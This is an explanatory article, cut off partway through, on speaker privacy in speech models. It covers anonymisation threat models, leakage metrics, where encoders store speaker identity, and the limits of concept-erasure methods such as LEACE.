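# Can feature-level edits reliably remove speaker identity from speech models?

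## What does it mean to remove a speaker's identity?

A speech model is a neural network that takes recorded speech as input, produces speech as output, or does both. Transcription services, voice assistants and synthetic narrators all use speech models. Developers often want only the words, but a recording also carries information about who is speaking, and that information tends to remain inside the network. Researchers have tried to remove it by retraining the network against a classifier that recognises speakers, adding calibrated noise, disguising the audio before anyone else receives it, and deleting whatever varies between speakers in the network's internal values. Deletions of this last kind are called feature-level edits, and they are attractive because the rest of the network can stay unchanged. Whether they work depends on what counts as removal, and people use the word in at least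 four different ways.

### From sound to vectors

Digital speech is typically a list of numbers, 16,000 for each second. A speech encoder turns that list into a much shorter sequence of vectors (ordered lists of numbers), one for each short slice of time. In three widely used systems, Meta's HuBERT, Microsoft's WavLM and the encoder half of OpenAI's Whisper, a slice lasts a fiftieth of a second, so ten seconds of speech become 500 vectors, each at least several hundred numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, every vector takes in some information from the others, so the vector for one slice of a vowel comes to depend on the sentence around it. The vectors at a layer are the model's representation of the recording, also called activations.

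None of this requires the names of speakers. According to *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues), WavLM learned by filling in hidden stretches of audio from 94,000 hours of speech, and Whisper learned by transcribing speech, with about five million hours used for a recent version.

A speaker embedding compresses the whole recording further, into a single vector, and recordings of the same person have vectors that lie close together. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*. Engineers train a network to identify which of its training speakers produced an utterance, then discard the network's output and use the values in its last hidden layer as the embedding. Those values also distinguish between people who were not in the training data.

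Automatic speaker verification compares embeddings of enrolment speech, which comes from a person whose name the operator knows, with the embedding of a trial recording of an unknown voice. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao et al., 2026) gives the standard procedure. The system averages the enrolment embeddings into one vector x, takes the trial embedding y, and computes their cosine similarity, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A score above some threshold means "same speaker". The technique was built to check that callers are who they claim to be, but a privacy attacker can use it unchanged, with a supposedly anonymous recording as the trial.

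### Four targets

For someone who works with encoders, removal means that nobody can identify the speaker from the vectors an encoder produces. For example, a phone might compute the vectors and send only those to a server for transcription, and its owner would like the server to get only the words from them. Feature-level edits directly aim for this kind of removal. The natural test is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the speaker from the edited vectors.

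A hospital that wants to share recorded consultations needs audio that nobody can link to the speaker, as does anyone about to post a clip online. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge* (Panariello, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2024) describes the second user, who worries that fraudsters will train a synthesiser on the clip and produce fake speech in the same voice. To check whether the released audio can still be linked to the speaker, the tester runs speaker verification on it.

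An actor may be happy to be recognised by her voice but object to a machine copying it. In that case, removing her identity means that a speech synthesiser will not imitate her, even when given a sample of her voice. A tester asks the synthesiser to imitate her and measures how similar the output is to her real recordings.

Finally, someone who has withdrawn consent to the use of their recordings may want a trained model to show no trace of them. The usual test is a membership inference attack, which queries a trained model to predict whether a particular example was in its training data (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*).

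Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Even if an encoder's vectors no longer contain speaker identity, an anonymiser built on it will usually feed a synthesiser several streams at once, commonly content features, a pitch track and a substitute speaker embedding. The pitch track still comes from the original speaker, so the audio may remain linkable to them. Conversely, an anonymiser changes recordings but leaves encoders unchanged, so the vectors an encoder produces from an untreated recording still contain the speaker's identity.

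Removing the traces a speaker's recordings leave in a model is also different from preventing the model from imitating her. Many current synthesisers can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, even if that voice was never in their training data. Deleting her recordings and retraining such a synthesiser from scratch would remove every trace of her, but it could still copy her voice. Doing the same with a speaker-verification model would not make her hard to recognise either, because these models can recognise people who are absent from their training data, as the people in a verification test normally are.

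### Carriers and attributes

A speaker's identity is carried by timbre (the colour that the throat, mouth and nose give to a sound), pitch, rhythm, the way a person forms particular sounds, and the choice of words. Most anonymisers target timbre. In *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how much several of these features disclose. They ranked everyone in a database by similarity to a test sample, noted the true speaker's rank, and repeated this to find the probability p of each rank. With N people in the database, finding the true speaker at a given rank discloses log₂(N × p) bits. That is zero bits if p equals the chance level of 1/N, and one bit if p is twice as large.

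Among 11,696 people in recorded telephone conversations, a histogram of pitch over 30 seconds ranked the correct speaker first in 0.38% of trials. That is about 44 times the rate expected from guessing, or roughly 5.5 bits of identifying information. Wording habits in two minutes of transcript did so in 0.58% of trials, and a histogram of speech sounds in 11%. A speaker embedding reached 97%, but among only 1,251 people in a different collection, so the comparison is loose. Information from independent cues adds up, so an edit that removes only one cue may leave enough in the others to identify the speaker.

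In *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues ran more than a million recordings through a voice converter that replaced the timbre but kept the timing. They then trained a verifier to identify the original speakers from the converted speech, so it had to rely largely on rhythm, intonation, accent and style. This verifier outperformed the standard one on anonymised speech. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, built an attack that uses only the timing of speech.

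Millions of people share a given sex, age or accent, so none of these alone identifies a speaker, but together they quickly reduce the number of possible speakers. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, labelled 72 celebrities by sex, three age bands, 29 accents and six professions. The combination of labels was unique for 38.9% of them, without any comparison of voices.

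In the same study, Rahman and colleagues trained a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict each attribute from a 192-number speaker embedding, then tested the probes on people held out of training. With many utterances per person, the probe for age was right 83% of the time, compared with 71% for random guessing in proportion to the age bands. The probe for sex was right 99% of the time, compared with 55% for guessing. A probe's accuracy means little without its chance level, which is 1/N for naming one of N equally frequent speakers. A successful probe proves that the information is present, but a failed one shows only that this classifier, with this much training data, did not find it. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, so it may miss information that a larger network would find.

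Hiding a speaker's identity and hiding attributes such as sex and accent are separate tasks. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) recovered both attributes from anonymised speech with near-perfect accuracy.

Outside knowledge narrows the pool of possible speakers in the same way. In *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026) gave 22,024 real speakers invented home locations that matched British census figures. They then measured how often an attacker could write a rule that fits exactly one person in a set of anonymised recordings. A random rule that fits each of N people with probability 1/N fits exactly one of them with probability (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), or about 37% for large N. With one utterance per speaker, the audio alone gave 38%, barely above chance. When the attacker also knew the speaker's small census area and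 household size, the figure was 72%, about 34 points above chance for the reduced pool. The locations were synthetic, so the exact figure should be treated with caution, but an anonymiser that looked safe on audio alone was not safe against an attacker who knew a little about the speaker.

### Putting a number on leakage

An attacker may face either of two tasks. In closed-set identification, the attacker has a list of N candidates that includes the speaker and picks the one with the highest score. Random guessing is correct with probability 1/N. In open-set verification, the attacker must decide whether a recording matches one known person, and the true speaker may be someone the attacker has never heard of.

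Any threshold for that decision produces false accepts (two different people judged to be the same) and false rejects (one person judged to be two). Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. An EER of 0% means perfect recognition and 50% is no better than chance, so a high EER is good for privacy.

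The equal error rate (EER) is convenient and nearly everyone reports it, but it doesn't account for the number of candidates. In *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) attacked one anonymiser using a single utterance per speaker. They identified the right person 77% of the time from 20 candidates and 21% of the time from 10,000, where chance is 0.01%. The EER hardly changed with the size of the pool. In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026) add that an attacker has no reason to use the equal-error threshold, which corresponds to the worst available policy when scores are well calibrated.

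The alternative is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. This is the share of same-speaker pairs accepted when the threshold is so high that only, say, one in 1,000 different-speaker pairs is accepted. Random guessing would score 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues argued for this measure in membership inference because average accuracy cannot show whether an attack identifies anyone with confidence.

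An example with invented scores shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose 100 people each have ten anonymised recordings, which gives 1,000 same-speaker comparisons. There are also 10,000 comparisons between different people, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. Anonymiser A works perfectly for 96 people, whose same-speaker scores are spread the same way as the different-speaker scores. It fails completely for the other four, whose 40 comparisons all score above 0.8. Anonymiser B leaks a little for everybody, with 520 of its same-speaker scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6 and the other 480 between 0 and 0.3.

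| | Anonymiser A | Anonymiser B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Same-speaker pairs accepted when 10 of 10,000 different-speaker pairs are | about 41 of 1,000 | about 1 of 1,000 |
| Pairs accepted at a threshold of 0.7 | 40, all correct | none |

For A, the share of false accepts at threshold t is 1 − t/0.6 and the share of false rejects is 0.96 × t/0.6. The two rates are equal, at 49.0%, when t ≈ 0.306. Judged by EER, the two systems are equally close to random guessing. But an attacker who faces A and names a speaker only when a score exceeds 0.7 will always name four people, all correctly.

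Real attacks with similar equal error rates (EERs) can perform very differently at a low false-positive rate. Tsaprazlis and colleagues gave an attacker 30 enrolment recordings per person and compared two ways of using them. Averaging the 30 embeddings gave an EER of 36.3%, and keeping only the best match among the 30 gave 35.1%. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, averaging identified 0.18% of same-speaker pairs and the best-match method identified 18.8%, about a hundred times as many.

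Different people are exposed under different conditions, which makes it hard to warn them. Dufour and colleagues scored 4,949 speakers under 18 combinations of anonymiser, verifier and amount of speech. In many combinations, speakers fell into two groups, those the attacker almost never linked and those it linked nearly every time. Only five speakers were easy to link in all 18 combinations, but 4,300 were easy to link in at least one.

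### What the attacker knows

All of these numbers depend on who is attacking. Suppose a woman phones a debt-advice charity. The charity puts each call through a voice anonymiser, which replaces the caller's voice with that of a pseudo-speaker, and publishes the anonymised recordings for research. Her employer has three voicemail messages from her and wants to know whether she called.

An ignorant attacker does not know that the published calls are disguised. The employer runs an ordinary verifier on the voicemails and the calls, finds no call that resembles her real voice, and gives up.

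A lazy-informed attacker knows the voice has been anonymised and can get the same software. The employer now anonymises the three voicemails too, so that both sides of the comparison have been processed the same way. The software will probably give her a different pseudo-speaker this time, because the employer cannot know which one the charity's copy used. The verifier is still one trained on natural speech.

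A semi-informed attacker also retrains the verifier. The employer downloads a public collection of speech with speaker labels, anonymises all of it, and uses the result for retraining. Because the labels still identify the original speakers, the verifier learns to use whatever traces of them remain after anonymisation. The employer then anonymises the voicemails and makes the comparison.

These definitions follow Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*. The idea of grading attackers by knowledge goes back to Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers*, who criticised all earlier work for assuming that the attacker was unaware of the disguise. The attacker's knowledge made a large difference in their tests of a neural voice converter that chose a new target voice for every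 utterance. The EER was 30.6% for the ignorant attacker and 5.4% for the semi-informed one, against 4.3% on untouched speech. The same conversion raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from 9.4% to 115% (it can pass 100% because inserted words count as errors), so it made the words unrecognisable to the software while barely hiding the speaker from the semi-informed attacker.

The term "semi-informed" does not fully specify how strong an attack is. When each user of that converter kept one fixed target voice, the semi-informed attacker's EER rose to 43%, which looks like excellent privacy but may partly reflect how the attacker was trained. That attacker had also given each training speaker one fixed target voice, and Panariello and colleagues report that drawing a new voice for each training utterance makes the attack stronger. Terminology also varies. The attacker that Vauquier and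 colleagues call "informed" is the one most of the field calls semi-informed. Weak tests are also still in use. *VoxTubeS* (2026), a set of anonymised speech corpora meant for redistribution, reports an EER measured with original enrolment recordings and off-the-shelf verifiers, which corresponds to the ignorant attacker.

Most of the shared practice in this area comes from the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a public contest held every two years since 2020. Entrants submit systems that disguise the speaker's voice while preserving the words and, since 2024, the emotion. The organisers measure privacy by EER and usefulness mainly by word error rate. The 2020 edition used ignorant and lazy-informed attackers, and a later analysis added the semi-informed attacker, which has been the standard since 2022. For the 2026 edition, Miao and colleagues train a verifier on about 9,000 hours of voice-converted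 speech and tune it to each entrant's system. They set minimum EERs of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and rank the systems that meet each minimum by how well they preserve the content.

The English privacy test is small, with 29 enrolled speakers, 997 same-speaker comparisons and 40,807 different-speaker comparisons. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would be based on about four false accepts, and the test could easily miss a weakness that affects one person in a hundred. The recordings are also audiobooks. As Chandra and colleagues point out, the wording of an audiobook reflects its author more than its reader, so the test provides little evidence about people who can be identified by their choice of words.

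## Where do speech models store information about the speaker?

An edit to an encoder's vectors can remove the speaker's identity and keep the words only if the two occupy different parts of those vectors. Anyone can say any word, so the speaker and the sequence of sounds vary independently, and a network that has to predict speech might therefore represent them separately. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) tested this idea in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, and their result made feature-level edits look feasible.

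### Perpendicular directions

Liu and colleagues studied three small encoders trained to predict speech a fraction of a second ahead. They used about eight minutes of speech from each of 40 speakers in LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. For each speaker, they averaged all the encoder's vectors, so that differences between speech sounds largely cancelled out. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the 40 averages. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread perpendicular to the first, and so on. They called the space spanned by the leading directions the speaker subspace. They repeated the analysis with an average for each phone (an individual speech sound, such as a vowel or an "s") to get a phone subspace.

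Two directions of length 1 are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when their dot product is 0. In the largest encoder, whose vectors have 512 numbers, Liu and colleagues compared each of the top 20 speaker directions with its closest phone direction. The dot products averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26, values that correspond to angles of about 83 and 75 degrees.

Deleting a speaker direction from a vector doesn't change the vector's position along any perpendicular direction. Deleting a unit-length speaker direction v from a vector z gives z′ = z − (z·v)v. If a phone direction w is perpendicular to v, then v·w = 0, so z′·w = z·w − (z·v)(v·w) = z·w. If every speaker direction were perpendicular to every phone direction, an engineer could delete the whole speaker subspace without affecting the information in the phone subspace.

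The separation was incomplete. When Liu and colleagues averaged by every combination of speaker and phone, ten of the top 13 directions matched phone directions only and one matched a speaker direction only. The other two, which matched both, separated men from women and also helped to distinguish phones.

An average of 0.13 is also close to what chance would produce. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the closest of 39 phone directions to a random one would typically have a dot product of around 0.1. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a more informative comparison in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, using an untrained copy of the same encoder. In the untrained copy, the first two speaker directions were strongly aligned with the first two phone directions, so the separation comes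 from training.

Mohamed and colleagues also extended the result to five more encoders, including HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 (an earlier encoder from Meta), using a measure that gives more weight to the directions that matter most. They deleted the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the one along which speakers differ most, and recorded how much of the variance among the phone averages remained after each deletion. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a score of 1 means that the deletions removed none of that variance. All six trained encoders scored high. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, though lower than the trained models.

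The pattern also appears in other languages. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* that speaker and phone subspaces were largely orthogonal in versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. The speaker subspace overlapped somewhat more with lexical tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words, than with phones. Deleting speaker directions may therefore remove more content in Mandarin than in English.

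### What the directions correspond to

Averaging over a single utterance also makes the speaker's identity stand out, because the voice stays fairly steady while the sounds change. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) examined a version of HuBERT that summarises each utterance in one vector, which behaves like a weighted average. Sorting utterances into categories by that vector removed 61% of the uncertainty about who was speaking.

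In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) applied PCA to such averages from the sixth layer of WavLM-Large, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. The first direction, along which utterances differed most, tracked average pitch and gender. The second tracked loudness and speaking rate, and several later ones each tracked one or two acoustic properties, such as the amount of high-frequency energy.

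Janse van Rensburg and colleagues tested whether these directions control the voice by adding a multiple of one direction to every vector in an utterance, then producing speech with a vocoder, a network that turns vectors back into audio. Moving along the first direction shifted average pitch between about 100 and 300 Hz and changed loudness by only 5 decibels. Some directions had no such effect. Jitter, a measure of how unsteady the pitch is, correlated with the first direction but did not change systematically when they moved along it. The experiment showed that an engineer can adjust parts of a voice separately, but they left open whether such changes would hide who is speaking. Their correlations also came from small curated sets with ten speakers each.

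WavLM stores pitch information in more than one place. In *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026), the same three researchers split the model's vectors into two factors, X ≈ CS. Each row of X is the vector for one slice of speech, the matching row of C represents that slice's content with 64 numbers, and S is a matrix fixed for each speaker. Changing one direction in S moved average pitch between 100 and 250 Hz. Changing one column of C moved it between 100 and 300 Hz, although that column had correlated only weakly with pitch. Editing S alone would therefore leave the pitch information in C, including the rise and fall of the voice within a sentence.

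This factorisation builds on a finding in *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025), which converted one voice into another by multiplying an encoder's vectors by a matrix. A pure rotation was enough for high-quality conversion. A rotation moves the vectors for different sounds in different ways, so subtracting a speaker's average may not remove the voice, although it would if the voice were just a constant added to every vector. Two speakers can have the same average even when one's vectors are a rotated version of the other's, and methods that compare only averages would miss that difference.

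### Which layers, and which moments

Speaker information is usually easiest to read in the early layers, but it persists throughout the network. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors over each utterance and trained small classifiers to identify which of 20 Mandarin speakers was talking. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Encoder | Best layer | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy at final layer |
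|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 1 of 12 | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| HuBERT | 5 of 12 | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1 of 12 | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Whisper (base) | 3 of 6 | 97.5% | 92.0% |

The task was easy with only 20 candidate speakers. When Zhou and colleagues used 98, WavLM's accuracy fell from about 97% in the first layers to 76% in the last four. That drop is much larger than the one with 20 speakers, but 76% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

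Some larger encoders do not follow this pattern. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, tested 11 encoders on 1,327 speakers. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 or earlier in ten of them, but at layer 19 of 24 in the large version of wav2vec 2.0. In several of the larger encoders, accuracy fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026) reports that gender is easiest to read about a third of the way through Whisper's encoders, compared with 15% in other speech recognisers of the same general design. An engineer therefore cannot use a general rule to choose which layer to edit.

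The length of speech given to the probe also affects accuracy. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on single vectors from wav2vec 2.0 instead of averages over an utterance. Accuracy on LibriSpeech speakers reached 73% at layer 3, fell to about 50% in layers 6 to 8, and peaked at 95% in the final layer. This peak may occur because late vectors contain information from the whole utterance. Mohamed and colleagues suggested the same explanation for untrained networks, where speaker accuracy also rises with depth.

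Fine-tuning the encoder to transcribe speech changes how speaker accuracy varies across layers. In the version that Shen and colleagues tested, accuracy declined towards the later layers but stayed above the baseline in every layer. The decline makes sense because a recogniser should give the same words whoever says them. Fine-tuning probably explains an apparent conflict with Mohamed and colleagues, who found the speaker especially hard to read in the late layers of wav2vec 2.0. They described the model as self-supervised, meaning trained without transcripts, but the version they name, base-960h, is one that Shen and colleagues list as fine-tuned for recognition.

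Shen and colleagues then reversed the probe, predicting each vector from known facts about the recording, including its acoustics, the phone and the speaker's identity. They measured how much worse the prediction became when they left one of these out. In the original and recognition-tuned encoders, leaving out the speaker worsened the prediction less than leaving out the acoustics or the phone. Speaker identity accounted for little of the variation in the recognition-tuned encoder's late layers, but a classifier could still identify the speaker from them.

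A version tuned to identify speakers showed the reverse pattern. Its top layers varied almost entirely with the speaker, and phone labels added almost nothing to the prediction, but a probe could still recover phones with better than baseline accuracy. Information can therefore be readable while contributing very little to the variance, which is a problem for PCA because it ranks directions by variance.

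Speaker information is also spread unevenly over time. Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, added silence to the start of each recording, ran it through HuBERT and divided the resulting vectors into 11 segments. A classifier given only the silent segment identified the speaker correctly 50% of the time, compared with 34% to 42% for the segments that contained speech. Adding the silence also made most of the other segments less informative about the speaker, as if speaker information had moved into the silence. Liu and colleagues excluded silent slices from their search for speaker directions, so their analysis could not show whether those slices carry identity along the same directions.

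### Speaker neurons

Some researchers have looked for individual neurons instead of directions. Each layer of these encoders contains a feed-forward block, which expands every vector into a longer list of values, often 3,072, and then compresses it again. Each value in the longer list is the output of one neuron. Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, looked for the neurons associated with speakers without using speaker labels.

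They sorted slices of speech into three clusters, which turned out to match broad types of sound, and sorted utterances into two clusters using an older kind of speaker embedding. The two utterance clusters largely separated men from women. They counted a neuron as active if its value was among the top 1% in a slice, then kept neurons whose activity was associated with only one cluster.

To test this selection, they deleted all the other neurons at once, leaving an average of 780 per layer in wav2vec 2.0. A classifier trained on the reduced network identified speakers with 70.7% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the full network. The usual method, deleting the neurons with the smallest weights, gave 63.4% when the same number were removed. When they pruned gradually and retrained between steps, the advantage shrank to 0.9 percentage points (58.3% against 57.4%).

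A test of privacy would delete the selected neurons and check whether the speaker can still be identified from the rest. Lin and colleagues were studying compression and did not run this test. Their results also suggest that the selected neurons are not specific to speakers. When a related encoder was gradually pruned, removing protection from the neurons tied to types of sound reduced speaker accuracy more (3.8 points) than removing it from those tied to the speaker clusters (2.8 points). Speaker information may also be found in the units of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a representation into simpler parts.

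### Why finding the speaker is not enough

All of these methods can find places that contain speaker information, but none can establish that the rest of the representation is free of it. Suppose an encoder produces vectors in which two perpendicular directions depend on the speaker, and four people have these average positions along them:

| Speaker | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −30 | 1 |
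| Ben | −10 | −3 |
| Chloe | 10 | 3 |
| Dev | 30 | −1 |

Suppose also that each person's recordings stay within 0.2 of these averages. Either column is then enough to identify the speaker. The variance of the averages is 500 along direction 1 and 5 along direction 2, so PCA ranks direction 1 first, with 99% of the variance between speakers. After an engineer deletes direction 1, even a linear classifier can still identify all four people without error, because their averages along direction 2 are at least 2 apart, ten times the largest deviation within one person's recordings. The 99% figure could therefore mislead the engineer into thinking that the deletion had removed nearly all the information about who is speaking.

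Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found this kind of redundancy in BERT, a text model. They trained a linear classifier to predict a person's gender from BERT's representation of their biography, then isolated the direction it used. A new classifier was 99.3% accurate when given only the position along that direction, and 98.7% accurate when given everything else. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate. A direction chosen by a method designed for erasure predicted gender just as well, but removing it lowered accuracy to 58.6%. How well a direction predicts gender is therefore a poor guide to how much gender information is lost when it is deleted. Naowarat and colleagues also found speaker information outside the speaker subspaces they fitted to HuBERT.

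Speech contains this redundancy before any encoder processes it. Zhou and colleagues filtered recordings of 100 English speakers into separate frequency bands and trained a classifier on each. The classifiers identified the speaker 92.1% of the time from the 1–4 kHz band and 89.3% of the time from the 4–8 kHz band. Encoders that take in 16,000 samples a second receive both bands.

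## Does subtracting a speaker subspace remove the speaker?

If deleting one speaker direction leaves the speaker readable along another, an engineer can find and delete that direction too. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. The engineer trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property. The classifier scores each vector by its dot product with a list of weights, so deleting the vector's component along those weights sets every score to zero. The engineer then trains a new classifier on the edited vectors, deletes its direction as well, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

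Ravfogel and colleagues used the procedure to remove gender associations from GloVe, a set of vectors that represent words. A linear classifier separated male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% after 35 rounds, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. Each round deletes at least one direction from the vectors, along with any other information in that direction, so erasing a property over many rounds can also remove a lot of other information.

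### Making the averages equal

Nora Belrose and colleagues' method, least-squares concept erasure (*LEACE*, 2023), replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. The formula relies on the fact that no linear classifier can learn to tell classes apart if they all have the same average vector.

To see why, suppose that Ana's and Ben's edited vectors both average m. A linear classifier gives each vector x a score a·x + c, where a high score means Ana and a low score means Ben. Averaging a speaker's scores gives the same result as scoring their average vector, so both speakers' scores average a·m + c. Training chooses a and c to minimise a penalty for wrong or uncertain scores. The usual penalties are convex, so the average penalty for a set of scores is at least as large as the penalty for their average. Replacing all of Ana's scores with a·m + c therefore cannot increase the average penalty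 on her vectors, and the same goes for Ben's. This means that no linear classifier can have a lower average penalty than the best classifier that gives every vector the same score, and that best score depends only on how often each speaker occurs. Conversely, if the two speakers' averages differ, some linear classifier will have a lower average penalty than any classifier that gives every vector the same score.

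Many edits make the averages equal, including one that sets every vector to zero. Among edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift, LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens them by stretching and squeezing the cloud of points until its spread is the same in every direction. P keeps only the part of a whitened vector that lies along directions in which the class averages differ. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

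To see what the whitening achieves, suppose an encoder's vectors have only two numbers, and the recordings contain two speakers, Ana and Ben, and two sounds, "ah" and "s". An "ah" adds (2, 2) to a vector and an "s" adds (−2, −2). Ana's voice adds (1, 0) and Ben's adds (−1, 0).

| Slice | Original vector | After deleting the horizontal direction | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, "ah" | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
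| Ana, "s" | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Ben, "ah" | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ben, "s" | (−3, −2) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |

Ana's vectors average (1, 0) and Ben's average (−1, 0), so the averages differ only horizontally. Deleting the horizontal direction makes them equal, but it also removes the horizontal part of the difference between "ah" and "s". For these four vectors, the LEACE formula reduces to subtracting x₁ − x₂ from the horizontal coordinate, x₁. Each sound affects both coordinates equally, so it cancels out of x₁ − x₂, which is 1 for both of Ana's vectors and −1 for both of Ben's. LEACE therefore moves every vector by 1 and restores the original positions of the sounds. Its average squared change is 1, compared with (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 for plain deletion.

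Both edits slide the vectors along the same horizontal line and differ only in how far each vector moves. That distance is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. The weights must move each speaker's average all the way to the centre. Many sets of weights do this, and the edit that changes the vectors least on average uses the set whose weighted sum varies least. After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so the variance of a weighted sum depends only on the length of the weight vector. The shortest weight vector that works points along the difference between the averages, which makes the edit a plain perpendicular deletion. LEACE can therefore whiten the vectors, make this deletion, and then undo the whitening.

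### What the guarantee covers

Two speakers' vectors can have the same overall average but different averages for individual sounds. Suppose that along some direction Ana's "ah" sits at 1 and her "s" at −1, while Ben's "ah" sits at −1 and his "s" at 1. If each speaker uses the two sounds equally often, both average zero, so LEACE deletes nothing along that direction. An attacker who first runs a phone recogniser and keeps only the "ah" slices can still tell the two apart every time. Real voices probably differ in this way to some extent, since Kamper and colleagues converted one voice to another with a rotation, which moves different sounds differently.

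Ravfogel and colleagues warned of the same problem in text, where gender might be unreadable across a whole set of biographies but readable among those of nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in photographs of faces. The study used LEACE to remove one attribute from the vectors of four image encoders, then tried to read that attribute among photographs that shared a second attribute. Across the 85 pairs of attributes tested, some of the erased information remained readable in all four encoders. The study's remedy is to equalise the averages separately within each group. In speech, that could mean equalising 40 speakers' averages within each of 39 phones. The differences between speakers could then span up to 39 directions for each phone, or 1,521 in total, about twice the 768 dimensions of the standard HuBERT's vectors.

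LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the edit. The formula uses the class averages and the spread of the vectors, which an engineer can only estimate from a sample. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe trained on that sample will score at chance by construction, so its failure is not evidence that the edit works on new recordings.

### A trial on gender

In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) used LEACE to remove gender from versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that transcribe speech. They fitted and applied an edit to the vectors at one layer, passed the edited vectors to the next layer, and repeated this through the last layer. To measure what remained, they trained linear probes on the average vector for each utterance.

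Immediately after each edit, the probes did little better than guessing. In the early layers, though, gender became almost fully detectable again after one more layer of processing. The edit had left traces that a linear probe could not detect, and the next layer's nonlinear operations made them detectable. Gender did not come back in the last two layers. A property erased in an early layer therefore may not stay erased in the network's output.

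The late layers were easier to edit because they encoded gender in only a few slices of each recording. Krishnan and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of ten evenly spaced slices. In the final layers, only the probes on the first and last slices could predict gender, and the rest were near chance. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that HuBERT stores speaker information in silence.

The edits barely changed wav2vec 2.0's word error rate, which went from 2.76% to 2.77% on LibriSpeech and from 23.96% to 24.18% on TIMIT, a collection of short sentences read by 630 Americans. HuBERT's rose more, from 2.07% to 2.90% on LibriSpeech, a relative increase of 40%, and from 19.23% to 21.57% on TIMIT. The wav2vec 2.0 result suggests that its recogniser made little use of gender, even though a probe could detect it. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) makes the general point that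 a probe can succeed by using information that the model does not use.

Gender has only two values in both datasets, so every new speaker belongs to a gender class that the edit already covers, whereas each new speaker is a new class for speaker identity.

### Testing on people outside the fitting data

Naowarat and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used vectors from layer 11 of HuBERT's 12, chosen because it is the best layer for recognising phones, and divided LibriSpeech recordings into three sets. They used one set, about five hours from 40 people, only to find the speaker subspace. The other two sets came from 40 different people. They trained the probes on 70% of each person's slices and tested them on the other 30%. Earlier erasure studies had often fitted the edit and trained the probe on the same data, where LEACE always passes a linear test.

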